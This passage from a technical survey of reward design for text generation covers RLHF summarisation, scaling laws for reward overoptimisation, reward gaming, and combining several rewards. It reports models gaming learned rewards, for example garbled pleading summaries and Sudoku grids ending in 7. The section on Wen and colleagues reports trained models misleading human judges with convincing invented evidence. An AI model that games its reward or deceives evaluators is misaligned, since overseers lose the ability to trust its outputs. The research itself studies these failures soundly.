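The judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61 per cent of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, which had only next-word training, 43 per cent of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the reward did better still. On a scale from 1 to 7, judges gave its summaries the top score 45 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the posters' summaries.

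The new models' summaries were longer, which partly explains why judges preferred them to the human-written summaries. After a statistical adjustment for length, the preference fell by about five percentage points, but judges still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65 per cent of the time. The models also wrote good summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles without any training on news.

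Collecting people's comparisons of summaries took thousands of hours of paid work. Putting the same effort into writing excellent summaries, and training a model to predict their next words, would have been too expensive. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning a reward and how much came from careful human work.

### ROUGE and the reward model on better summaries

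Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often different scores agreed with a human judge on which of two summaries was better. The table gives these percentages for pairs of summaries written by two 6.7-billion-parameter models. Random choice would agree with the judge about half the time.

| Judge or score | Pairs from the next-word model | Pairs from the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Another human judge | 70.8 | 60.4 |
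| Reward model | 69.7 | 62.3 |
| ROUGE | 56.9 | 49.9 |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9 | 55.8 |

On the better model's summaries, ROUGE matched the judges' preferences no more often than chance. The judges also agreed with each other less often, probably because those summaries were closer in quality. The reward model still agreed with a judge about as often as a second judge did, even though the policy had been trained to maximize the reward model's score.

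The researchers compared ROUGE and the reward model as training targets using best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a fixed model generates $n$ summaries and the highest-scoring one is kept. They tested $n$ up to 2,048. Choosing by ROUGE improved the summaries less than choosing by the reward model, and quality peaked at a smaller $n$.

ROUGE can never score a summary above the reference, even if the summary is better, but a reward model can.

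A reward model can also give very bad summaries high scores. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Summary quality rose at first and then fell, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its scores became anti-correlated with the judges' preferences. For a post about a landlord who had not repaired a broken fridge, the most heavily optimised policy wrote a summary that begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???"

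Nearly all the printed examples from this policy have insults in the middle and a plea for help at the end. Another test suggests a reason for the pleas. The researchers took posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the posters' own summaries. Their final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the pointless question about two thirds of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred it only about a quarter of the time. The policy had trained on an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, so it may have been exploiting the same error.

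### How much optimisation can a reward model take?

Measuring this rise and fall precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

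Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. The gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. The researchers fitted the first formula to data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

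The second formula gives the point where training should stop. Its derivative is zero at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain peaks at $\beta d^*$. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the gain peaks at about 1.5, when the KL divergence is about 55. The gain falls to zero at a divergence of about 400, and further training makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could train on them for longer before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than chance. Larger policies did not overoptimise more, which surprised the researchers. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

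Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also describes how often GPT-4 preferred the outputs of policies trained this way.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the number of comparisons, $M$, to the picture. If $K$ is the KL divergence that the designer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

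$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

When comparisons are the limiting factor, going from a thousand to a million of them raises the gain by only about 41 per cent. Allowing more divergence doesn't help unless the designer also collects more comparisons. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the predicted curve fitted closely, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. The theory treats the quality of each text as independent of every other, so a comparison gives no information about texts outside it. Reward models are useful because they generalise to other texts, so the close fit is surprising.

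These experiments measure how far one reward model departs from another model. Gao and colleagues point out that the experiments leave out a second source of error, the difference between what the judges choose and what people want.

### Length and other shortcuts

The best-known error in reward models is a preference for length. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit made the summary longer, the model preferred the edited version 89 per cent of the time, as people did. When the edit made it shorter, people still preferred it 76 per cent of the time, but the model did so only 63 or 66 per cent of the time (the paper gives both figures).

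A reward model could learn to favour longer summaries even from accurate judgements. Longer summaries often cover more, so length predicts people's choices within the training data, but a policy can then produce summaries so long that the pattern no longer holds. Gao and colleagues saw policies give very long answers where a short one would have been better. A penalty for length doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse, perhaps because the policy learned other shortcuts. Gehrmann's 2025 survey still lists a bias towards length among the known faults of reward models, along with preferences for confident answers and for style over content.

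In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) describe three ways such errors get into a learned reward. One is a small group of wrong labels. They trained a reward model to tell whether a completed Sudoku grid, written as a sequence of numbers, was valid. Among a million examples, 500 were invalid grids deliberately labelled valid, and these were the only examples that ended in 7. The reward model was 99.3 per cent accurate on test data. A policy trained on it soon ended about 85 per cent of its grids in 7, and fewer than 15 per cent of them were valid. Ordinary next-word training on the same flawed data produced valid grids 74.7 per cent of the time.

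Correct labels can also contain misleading patterns. Experts had marked the errors in a set of Chinese–English translations, and 98.3 per cent of the ellipses ("...") happened to fall outside the marked errors. A translation model trained on a reward learned from these labels put ellipses in more than three quarters of its translations. In another run, the model overused the word "conduct", writing that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence".

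The third cause is a gap in the reward model's training data. One reward model was trained to predict whether a summary was faithful to a group of articles, but its training data included no summaries shorter than seven tokens. When a policy was trained on this reward, more than 90 per cent of its summaries had at most two tokens. BLEURT, a metric trained on expert ratings of translations, had almost no repetitive translations in its training data. Using it as a reward raised the BLEURT score from 63.9 to 65.5, but long translations became more repetitive.

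Pang and colleagues used small models and aimed to show that these failures can happen rather than how often they do. Still, their experiments show that accuracy on held-out judgements is weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise.

### When the judges are wrong

People could see at once that the fridge summary was bad, but in other tasks, training may produce errors that people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge model outputs from before and after reward training. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs. Judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

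For the questions, the researchers used one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on the public's general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, similar to how their judges checked programs. The table shows how often people approved of wrong outputs.

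| Task and reward | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

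When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The time limit probably made it worse, since judges had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Judges with more time or expertise might have been misled less often.

The result is also a reason to doubt the usual check on a reward, which is to ask people whether the outputs improved. In this experiment, people would have reported progress when there was almost none. Gehrmann notes that many reward models and metrics already outperform non-expert judges, so only the highest-quality judgements can improve them further.

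### Are reward models just another kind of metric?

Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are largely the same thing, since they do the same job and both pick up misleading patterns. Yet the two research fields rarely use each other's work. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, less than 10 per cent of citations were from one field to the other. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, compared their reward model with ROUGE but not with metrics that compare meanings, so their study doesn't show how much the reward model improved on the best alternatives of the time.

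Gehrmann gives two examples of the drawbacks of this separation. The first uses a benchmark for reward models in which the task is to pick which of two translations people rated higher. CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, was right on 86 per cent of the hard English–Chinese cases, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4o, but it did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. The second is the experiment in which language models judged whether articles supported their summaries. Their judgements had a correlation of at most 0.50 with human judgements, compared with 0.59 for a metric trained for the task. Both tests used general language models as judges, so they are weaker evidence about reward models trained on comparisons.

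Gehrmann wants the fields to stay separate. A metric should measure a clearly defined quality reproducibly, while a reward model has to cover many tasks and reflect one organisation's policies. Relying on a few shared benchmarks would also encourage developers to optimise for them.

Even if a reward model is a kind of metric, it has advantages over ROUGE as a reward. It needs no reference, so a policy can train on any text. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, it also remained useful on summaries good enough that ROUGE could no longer rank them. People can also improve it by collecting more data or using a larger model. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

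Researchers can also correct the reward model as training goes on. When a policy starts to earn reward for bad text, judges can compare its latest outputs and the researchers can retrain the reward model on the results. Pang and colleagues consider this effective but expensive. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of optimisation into $k$ rounds with fresh comparisons would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Their calculation assumes that the judges choose correctly, so it does not cover the convincing wrong answers that Wen and colleagues found.

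## Can word-overlap metrics still train today's language models?

Word-overlap metrics can still train modern language models, but the gains depend on the starting model and the references. Two studies from 2025 used word overlap as the reward when training such models with GRPO, and got opposite results. In one, a pretrained model trained on BLEU performed almost as well as a copy trained on a reward model. In the other, training on ROUGE-L made two models worse, as judged by GPT-4.

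### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first tested whether BLEU can predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and left out ties. The prompts had no reference answers, so the researchers used other language models to write some. With several references, BLEU counts a word sequence as a match if it appears in any of them.

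With five references from strong models, BLEU's ranking of two answers matched the user's preference 74.2 per cent of the time. Choosing the longer answer matched it 65.1 per cent of the time, and two reward models matched it 76.7 and 77.6 per cent of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU came close to the reward models. One prompt asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer scored 0.18 and the other 0.10, partly because the better answer matched the reference's language headings and the figure 6.1.

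This test was probably easier than training, because training compares answers from a single model. ROUGE had matched human choices no more often than chance when both summaries came from the same well-trained model.

The researchers then trained two pretrained models from Alibaba's Qwen family and one pretrained Llama model. They first gave the Llama model some next-word training so that it could handle chat prompts. They chose 5,000 prompts from a pool of 50,000, taking those on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Each prompt had one reference, written by a person or a language model. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, graded by GPT-4.1 mini.

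| Training | Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Next-word, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Next-word, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models. A random reward hardly helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains came from what BLEU measures and not just from running GRPO.

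Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. One answer in each pair came from the 7-billion-parameter model trained on BLEU, and the other from the same-sized model trained on the reward model. One researcher found the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good 67.5 per cent of the time, and the other 52.5 per cent. These figures include ties, so the second researcher preferred the other model's answer 47.5 per cent of the time. The test makes a large disadvantage for BLEU unlikely, but it is too small to show that the two rewards work equally well.

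An automatic fact checker rated the BLEU-trained model higher than the model trained with the reward model on two sets of questions, and about the same on a third. The BLEU-trained Qwen models also began 27 and 52 per cent of their answers with "Certainly!". Fewer than 1 per cent of the references contained the word, so the reward can't have taught them this directly. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency left over from pretraining, since the models trained with the reward model often began with "Sure!".

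An outside comparison was less favourable to BLEU. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compared the published BLEU-trained Llama model with a Llama model trained using a reward model. The one trained using a reward model scored about 13 points higher on average on chat and creative writing, but it had also learned to reason before answering, so the reward may explain only part of the difference.

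### ROUGE-L as a reward for long answers

Li and colleagues started from Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. They trained these models on about 29,500 prompts from three datasets. The references were explanations by Reddit users, answers from an older OpenAI model, and passages from existing documents for which a language model had written instructions.

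They compared ROUGE-L and BERTScore with a general reward model and with PrefBERT, a scorer they had built themselves. PrefBERT has only 150 million parameters. It reads the reference and the answer together and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Training on 19,000 rated answers minimised the squared error

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat r_i - \frac{s_i-1}{4}\right)^2,$$

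where $s_i$ is the actual rating and $\hat r_i$ the prediction. PrefBERT needs a reference, as ROUGE does, but it can learn which differences from the reference matter.

GPT-4 graded about 3,300 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also graded the larger models' answers to 150 prompts.

| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 | 3B, GPT-4 | 3B, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
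| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| General reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| Next-word | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 |

Both models got worse after training with ROUGE-L and better after training with PrefBERT, according to GPT-4's grades. The smaller model declined more under ROUGE-L, with the share of its answers graded 4 or higher falling from 39 to 9 per cent.

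People rated the larger model slightly higher after ROUGE-L training than before, so they did not see the decline. They rated it only 0.05 below the PrefBERT-trained model, but that gap is doubtful because the printed overall average for PrefBERT, 3.36, is lower than its average on each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.60 and 3.50). The PrefBERT-trained model has a clearer lead in the share of answers that people graded 4 or higher, at 51 per cent to 42. Nobody collected human ratings of the smaller models.

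GPT-4 and the human graders disagreed most about the general reward model. Training on it lengthened the average answer from 194 words to 710. GPT-4 graded these answers highest, but people found them too long. By the human ratings, ROUGE-L was a better reward than the general one.

ROUGE-L training still made the answers more repetitive and more generic. The share of repeated word pairs rose from 4.7 to 8.6 per cent. When a prompt asked the model to categorise a list of AI technologies, it tended to define each one instead.

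### What could explain the different results?

Reference quality probably explains much of the difference. Next-word training on the references raised every model's average score in the BLEU study but sharply lowered both models' scores in the ROUGE-L study. This suggests that the ROUGE-L study's references were often worse than what its models could already write, so rewarding the models for resembling them made their answers worse. Li and colleagues note that the Reddit answers are informal and sometimes incorrect. The smaller model's grade fell by 0.95 on the Reddit questions and by 0.40 or less on the other two datasets, which fits this explanation, but the larger model's grade fell by about the same amount on all three. Poor references also can't be the whole explanation, because both models improved when trained with PrefBERT, which used the same references.

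Chang and colleagues tested references directly by retraining the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 1,000 hardest prompts.

| Source of references | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Training with five references worked no better than training with the dataset's single one, and references from a small Llama model were almost as useful as Claude's. Gemini was the highest-ranked of these models on Chatbot Arena, yet training on its references produced almost no gain over the starting score of 34.3. A likely reason is that Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the model being trained could write at most 512. BLEU's brevity penalty would cut even a 512-token answer's score by about a quarter against a 670-token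 reference.

The BLEU study also tested whether the difficulty of the training prompts mattered. With 1,000 prompts, the average score was 45.3 for the hardest, 40.7 for a random selection and 33.4 for the easiest, slightly below the starting score. The ROUGE-L study did not select prompts by difficulty. But random prompts also produced a clear gain with BLEU, so prompt selection alone can't explain why ROUGE-L made models worse.

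The starting models may matter too. Chang and colleagues found that next-word training before GRPO helped Llama, but the Qwen models did better without it. The team did not try BLEU on fully instruction-tuned models, which were the only kind used in the ROUGE-L study. The pretrained Qwen model answered a request for headlines with irrelevant computer code and some Korean. BLEU rewards such a model for writing answers similar to a reference, so it learns what kind of answer to give. This would also explain why the model learned nothing from easy prompts. The models in the ROUGE-L study had already learned to answer in a suitable form. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model scores 51.2 on the same benchmarks, above the BLEU-trained model's 44.6, so BLEU may have less to add to instruction-tuned models.

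The choice between BLEU and ROUGE-L probably matters less. Neither study compared them directly, but Chang and colleagues tried combining the two. The combination scored 41.6, against 44.2 for BLEU alone with the same number of references. Both studies also tried BERTScore. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average to 44.2 in the BLEU study but lowered both models' grades in the ROUGE-L study, so the same metric can help in one setting and harm in another.

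Li and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L gave too weak a signal, since the reward rose by only 0.05 during training. GRPO rescales differences in reward, so their small size should matter only if they are mostly noise.

The judges could also explain some of the conflict. Both studies relied mainly on an OpenAI language model to judge outputs, and the human ratings in the ROUGE-L study contradicted GPT-4's judgment of the larger model. The smaller model's decline is too large to dismiss, but without human ratings it is unclear how much worse readers would find its output.

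### Speech and X-ray reports

Some tasks have references that closely resemble what the model should write. In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter IBM model to answer questions about audiobook recordings. A language model generated the reference answers.

| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
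|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.74 | 51.26 | 53.01 |
| Next-word | 40.88 | 61.50 | 64.64 |
| BLEU reward | 44.90 | 64.88 | 68.48 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 37.95 | 65.44 | 59.27 |
| METEOR reward | 37.69 | 62.63 | 70.25 |

Each metric was highest when it was also the reward, as in the captioning experiments of 2016, but all three rewards raised all three metrics above the starting scores. Compared with next-word training, however, optimising ROUGE-L alone gave a higher ROUGE-L score but lower BLEU and METEOR scores. The study had no human evaluation, so its results can show only that the outputs matched the references better.

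*MO-GRPO* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in translation. Training with ordinary GRPO on two rewards raised one but lowered the other, BLEURT, the metric learned from expert ratings.

In chest X-ray reports, word overlap has sometimes worked better than a reward based on clinical facts. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards on an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on such reports. One was GLEU, the overlap score from Google's translation system. Another was RadGraph F1, which extracts the findings and their relations from the generated and reference reports and measures how closely they agree. CheXbert F1 compares the conditions that a classifier identifies in each report.

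| Reward | ROUGE-L | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.0 | 19.0 | 49.0 | 207 |
| GLEU | 29.8 | 25.3 | 56.0 | 209 |
| BERTScore | 29.0 | 23.9 | 56.5 | 206 |
| RadGraph F1 | 22.8 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 93 |

Training on GLEU improved every measure in the study, while training on the clinical measure RadGraph F1 improved only that measure and cut the reports to less than half their length. Training on GLEU even produced a higher RadGraph F1 score than training on RadGraph F1 did, although the reward used a slightly different version of RadGraph F1 from the one in the table. A model can apparently exploit RadGraph F1 by mentioning only a few findings, whereas GLEU penalises both missing and extra words.

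*REVA-PO* (2026) also found that training on BLEU consistently improved clinical measures. In one of its examples, RadGraph F1 gave the worse of two reports 0.75 and the better one 0.50, while BLEU ranked them correctly. Radiologists use many standard phrases, so matching their words often means matching their findings. But a wrong "no" still barely lowers the overlap score, and the clinical gains don't show that the reports are safe to use.

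Other clinical rewards have worked better but reduced word overlap. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) rewarded agreement on 14 conditions. This raised the clinical score from 0.385 to 0.514 but halved BLEU-4, from 0.094 to 0.046. Adding a small BLEU reward in a later training phase raised BLEU-4 to 0.097 without lowering the clinical score.

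Rewards that compare meaning can also involve such trade-offs. In *SDR*, Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026) used a reward that matches each sentence of a generated report to the sentence closest in meaning in the reference, and vice versa. On one dataset, this reward raised a 2-billion-parameter model's BERTScore from 0.339 to 0.367 but lowered its RadGraph F1 from 0.247 to 0.224. The two larger models improved on both metrics.

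### Comparing samples with each other

If good references are scarce, a reward can compare a model's outputs with each other. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, had the model write $G$ outputs for each input and gave output $y_i$ the reward

$$\hat u(y_i) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} u(y_i, y_j),$$

where $u$ is the similarity of two outputs. They measured similarity with BLEURT, not word overlap. The idea comes from a method that generates many outputs, compares every pair and keeps the one most similar to the rest. With 32 outputs, that method needs 1,024 comparisons for each input. Training on the consensus reward moves this work to the training stage, after which the model writes only one output.

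The researchers tested two models on translation from English into three languages and scored the results with COMET, a learned metric that was not part of the reward. Training raised the average score from 0.616 to 0.719, slightly above the 0.711 achieved by generating many outputs and comparing them. Training with a random reward raised it to 0.638, so about a fifth of the gain did not depend on the consensus. A variant without GRPO's division by the standard deviation reached 0.748. On XSum, training raised a Llama model's ROUGE score from 0.362 to 0.410, although the reward used no reference summaries.

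A consensus can be wrong, though. Suppose three of four summaries say a court accepted an appeal, and one correctly says the court rejected it. If identical summaries have a similarity of 1 and the correct one has a similarity of 0.8 to the others, each false summary gets a reward of 0.95 and the true one gets 0.85. Training then makes the true summary less likely. The method therefore needs a model that is usually right, which may be why the two smallest models tested on XSum, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, got worse. The study did not ask people to judge the outputs.

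### When has an overlap reward worked?

Overlap rewards have worked when the references were better than the model's own outputs and of a length the model could produce. A designer can check the references with little compute by training a copy of the model to predict their next words. If that makes the copy worse, as it did in the ROUGE-L study, rewarding the model for matching the same references is risky.

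Better answers to the task must also tend to share more words with the reference, as with short answers about a recording and with standard X-ray findings. Mathematics doesn't meet this condition because two correct solutions can look quite different, and Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agreed poorly with people's preferences there.

Training may also need a KL penalty. Elmakies and colleagues found that training became unstable without one, although a strong penalty reduced the gains.

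Even under these conditions, an overlap reward may add little to ordinary next-word training. When Chang and colleagues ran next-word training for as many steps as GRPO, it did better than GRPO with the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and almost as well on Llama. The reward did better in the speech experiments. On English–German translation, next-word training lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's BLEU score from 32.48 to 31.62, while GRPO with the BLEU reward raised it to 35.08. But BLEU was both the reward and the test in that comparison, and GRPO took far more computation.

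## How should several rewards be combined?

No reward described so far measures everything a reader wants from a text, so designers often combine several. They might reward a summary for making only claims its source supports, for covering the main points and for being short. Some combinations work well, but in the worst cases below, training increased the reward that was easiest to raise and ruined the quality that mattered most.

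### Why training needs one number

Each update moves the model's parameters in one direction. If summary A beats summary B on every reward, the update should make A more likely relative to B. If A is better supported but B covers more, the update can still favor only one of them. A designer with three rewards therefore has to combine them into one multiplier for each output, or use them in turn and let the updates add up.

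The commonest solution is a weighted sum,

$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_K r_K(x,y).$$

A weighted sum trades one quality for another at a constant rate. With a weight of 0.7 on support and 0.3 on coverage, a gain of more than 0.07 in coverage outweighs a loss of 0.03 in support, however poor the support already is.

A weighted sum, which trades one score for another at a constant rate, can favour lopsided texts. Suppose a model can write three summaries of an article. X scores 1.0 for support and 0.2 for coverage, Y scores 0.2 and 1.0, and Z scores 0.55 on both. With equal weights that add up to 1, X and Y get 0.60 and Z gets 0.55. No other weights put Z first, although many readers would prefer it. Multiplying the two scores puts Z first, at 0.30 to 0.20, because a low score on either quality greatly lowers the whole reward. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in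 Language Model Alignment* (2024) tried multiplying scores for length, lack of repetition and relevance to the query. Rewarding length alone did not steadily raise the score from the reward model used as the standard.

### Taking turns

To avoid choosing weights for their saliency and entailment rewards, Pasunuru and Bansal alternated between them, training on one reward for one batch of articles and on the other for the next. If the steps are small, two of these updates have nearly the same effect as one update on the sum of the rewards. Alternating therefore amounts to using equal weights, and a reward whose scores vary more still has more influence. The combined rewards did well, but the main results include no weighted sum, so they don't show that alternating was better than using one.

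Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal (2020), in *DORB*, criticised this method because the designer still has to choose how often to use each reward. They left that choice to a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial which of several options works best. After each round of training, the program rescales each of the model's scores on validation data to run from 0 to 1, based on that score's recent history, and averages them. The bandit uses the average to pick the next reward.

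They tested this on writing questions about a passage. The three rewards were ROUGE-L, the estimated probability that the generated question paraphrased the reference question, and the probability that a question-answering model would answer it correctly. BLEU-4, which was not one of the rewards, was 18.36 with alternation, 18.31 with random selection and 18.68 with the bandit. People rated 200 questions from each model on a five-point scale. Average relevance was 4.28 after training on ROUGE-L alone, 4.40 with alternation and 4.56 with the bandit, while coherence hardly changed.

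The bandit therefore seems to help, but the designer still has to choose weights. It measures progress by an equal average of the rescaled scores, so a designer who cared mostly about answerable questions would need to weight that average differently. The researchers did not test fixed weights because the search would take too many training runs. Trying 100 values for each of three weights would require a million.

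### Setting targets instead of weights

A designer may find it easier to say how much of a quality is enough than to weight it. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) set a target for each reward at the point where raising it further stops helping. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, and the other measured whether a reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information.

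They first trained on each reward alone and watched an evaluation score, which rose and then fell. Because the two rewards affect each other, they also fitted a surface to all the results and used its highest point to set both targets together. In the final training, the model stayed as close as possible to its starting point while meeting the targets. If $v_0$ is the score for staying close, $v_i$ the average value of reward $i$ and $\theta_i$ its target, training solves

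$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\mu \ge 0} \; v_0 + \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i - \theta_i).$$

Each $\mu_i$ is a weight that changes during training. If the target is 0.50, for example, the weight rises while the average reward is below 0.50 and falls once it is above. In the version that did best, the weight can become negative, so training lowers a reward that has overshot its target.

This version beat a fixed weighted sum, even though both methods had the same number of preliminary tuning runs. It also held up better when the researchers trained three times as long. Its drawback is that the targets must be set precisely, which requires some access to the true objective. Targets 10 per cent lower or higher gave worse final results. In this study, an average of other automatic metrics stood in for the true objective, so the results don't show that people would prefer the replies.

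A policy can also meet targets for average scores while writing bad summaries. If it writes X half the time and Y half the time, it averages 0.60 for both support and coverage. It would meet a target of 0.55 for each without ever writing a balanced summary.

### When one reward varies more than another

When rewards are summed, the size of each reward matters less than how much it varies between outputs, because training subtracts the average. The table shows four summaries of one article. The last two columns give the multipliers from applying GRPO to the sum and from normalising each reward separately before adding them.

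| Summary | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Multiplier from sum | Multiplier from separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.42 | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | −1.34 | −0.89 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.50 | 1.18 | −0.51 | −0.89 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.90 | 1.56 | 1.25 | 0.00 |

Readability varies ten times as much as accuracy here, so the sum ranks the summaries in the same order as readability. Summary D gets the largest multiplier even though it is the least accurate. Normalising each reward separately gives the largest multiplier to A, which is the most accurate and the second most readable.

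*MO-GRPO* proves the general result for large groups of outputs. If the rewards are uncorrelated and reward $i$ has standard deviation $\sigma_i$, its correlation with the GRPO multiplier is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}}.$$

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the summed reward are 0.20 and 0.98. The paper's method, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

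The researchers tested it on translation with two rewards, BLEURT for accuracy and an automatic readability score. With ordinary GRPO, a Llama model translating into Japanese learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually to answer in English. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The next table gives results for the same model translating into Chinese. The win rate is how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translation to the starting model's. The runs in the last two rows add a large penalty for text in any language other than Chinese.

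| Training | BLEURT | Not in Chinese (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.69 | 14.7 | 50.0 |
| GRPO on the sum | 0.62 | 68.7 | 33.2 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.71 | 5.6 | 71.7 |
| GRPO with language penalty | 0.70 | 1.2 | 71.5 |
| MO-GRPO with language penalty | 0.71 | 0.6 | 74.0 |

Ordinary GRPO produced text in the wrong language more than two thirds of the time, and MO-GRPO largely prevented this. But the penalty worked about as well, which suggests that the readability score contributed as much to the problem as adding the rewards did. To use the penalty, though, a designer must already know about the loophole. GRPO on the summed rewards was not always harmful. For two of the three models translating into Japanese, GPT-4o-mini preferred the GRPO-trained model's translations to the starting model's, though less often than it preferred MO-GRPO's, and no people judged the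 translations.

Normalising also determines how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another. In the table of four summaries, a gain of 0.01 in accuracy offsets a loss of 0.10 in readability, only because the readability scores happened to vary ten times as much. For another article, equal gains and losses could cancel out. Normalising also removes the effect of any weight applied beforehand, so multiplying the accuracy scores by ten would change nothing.

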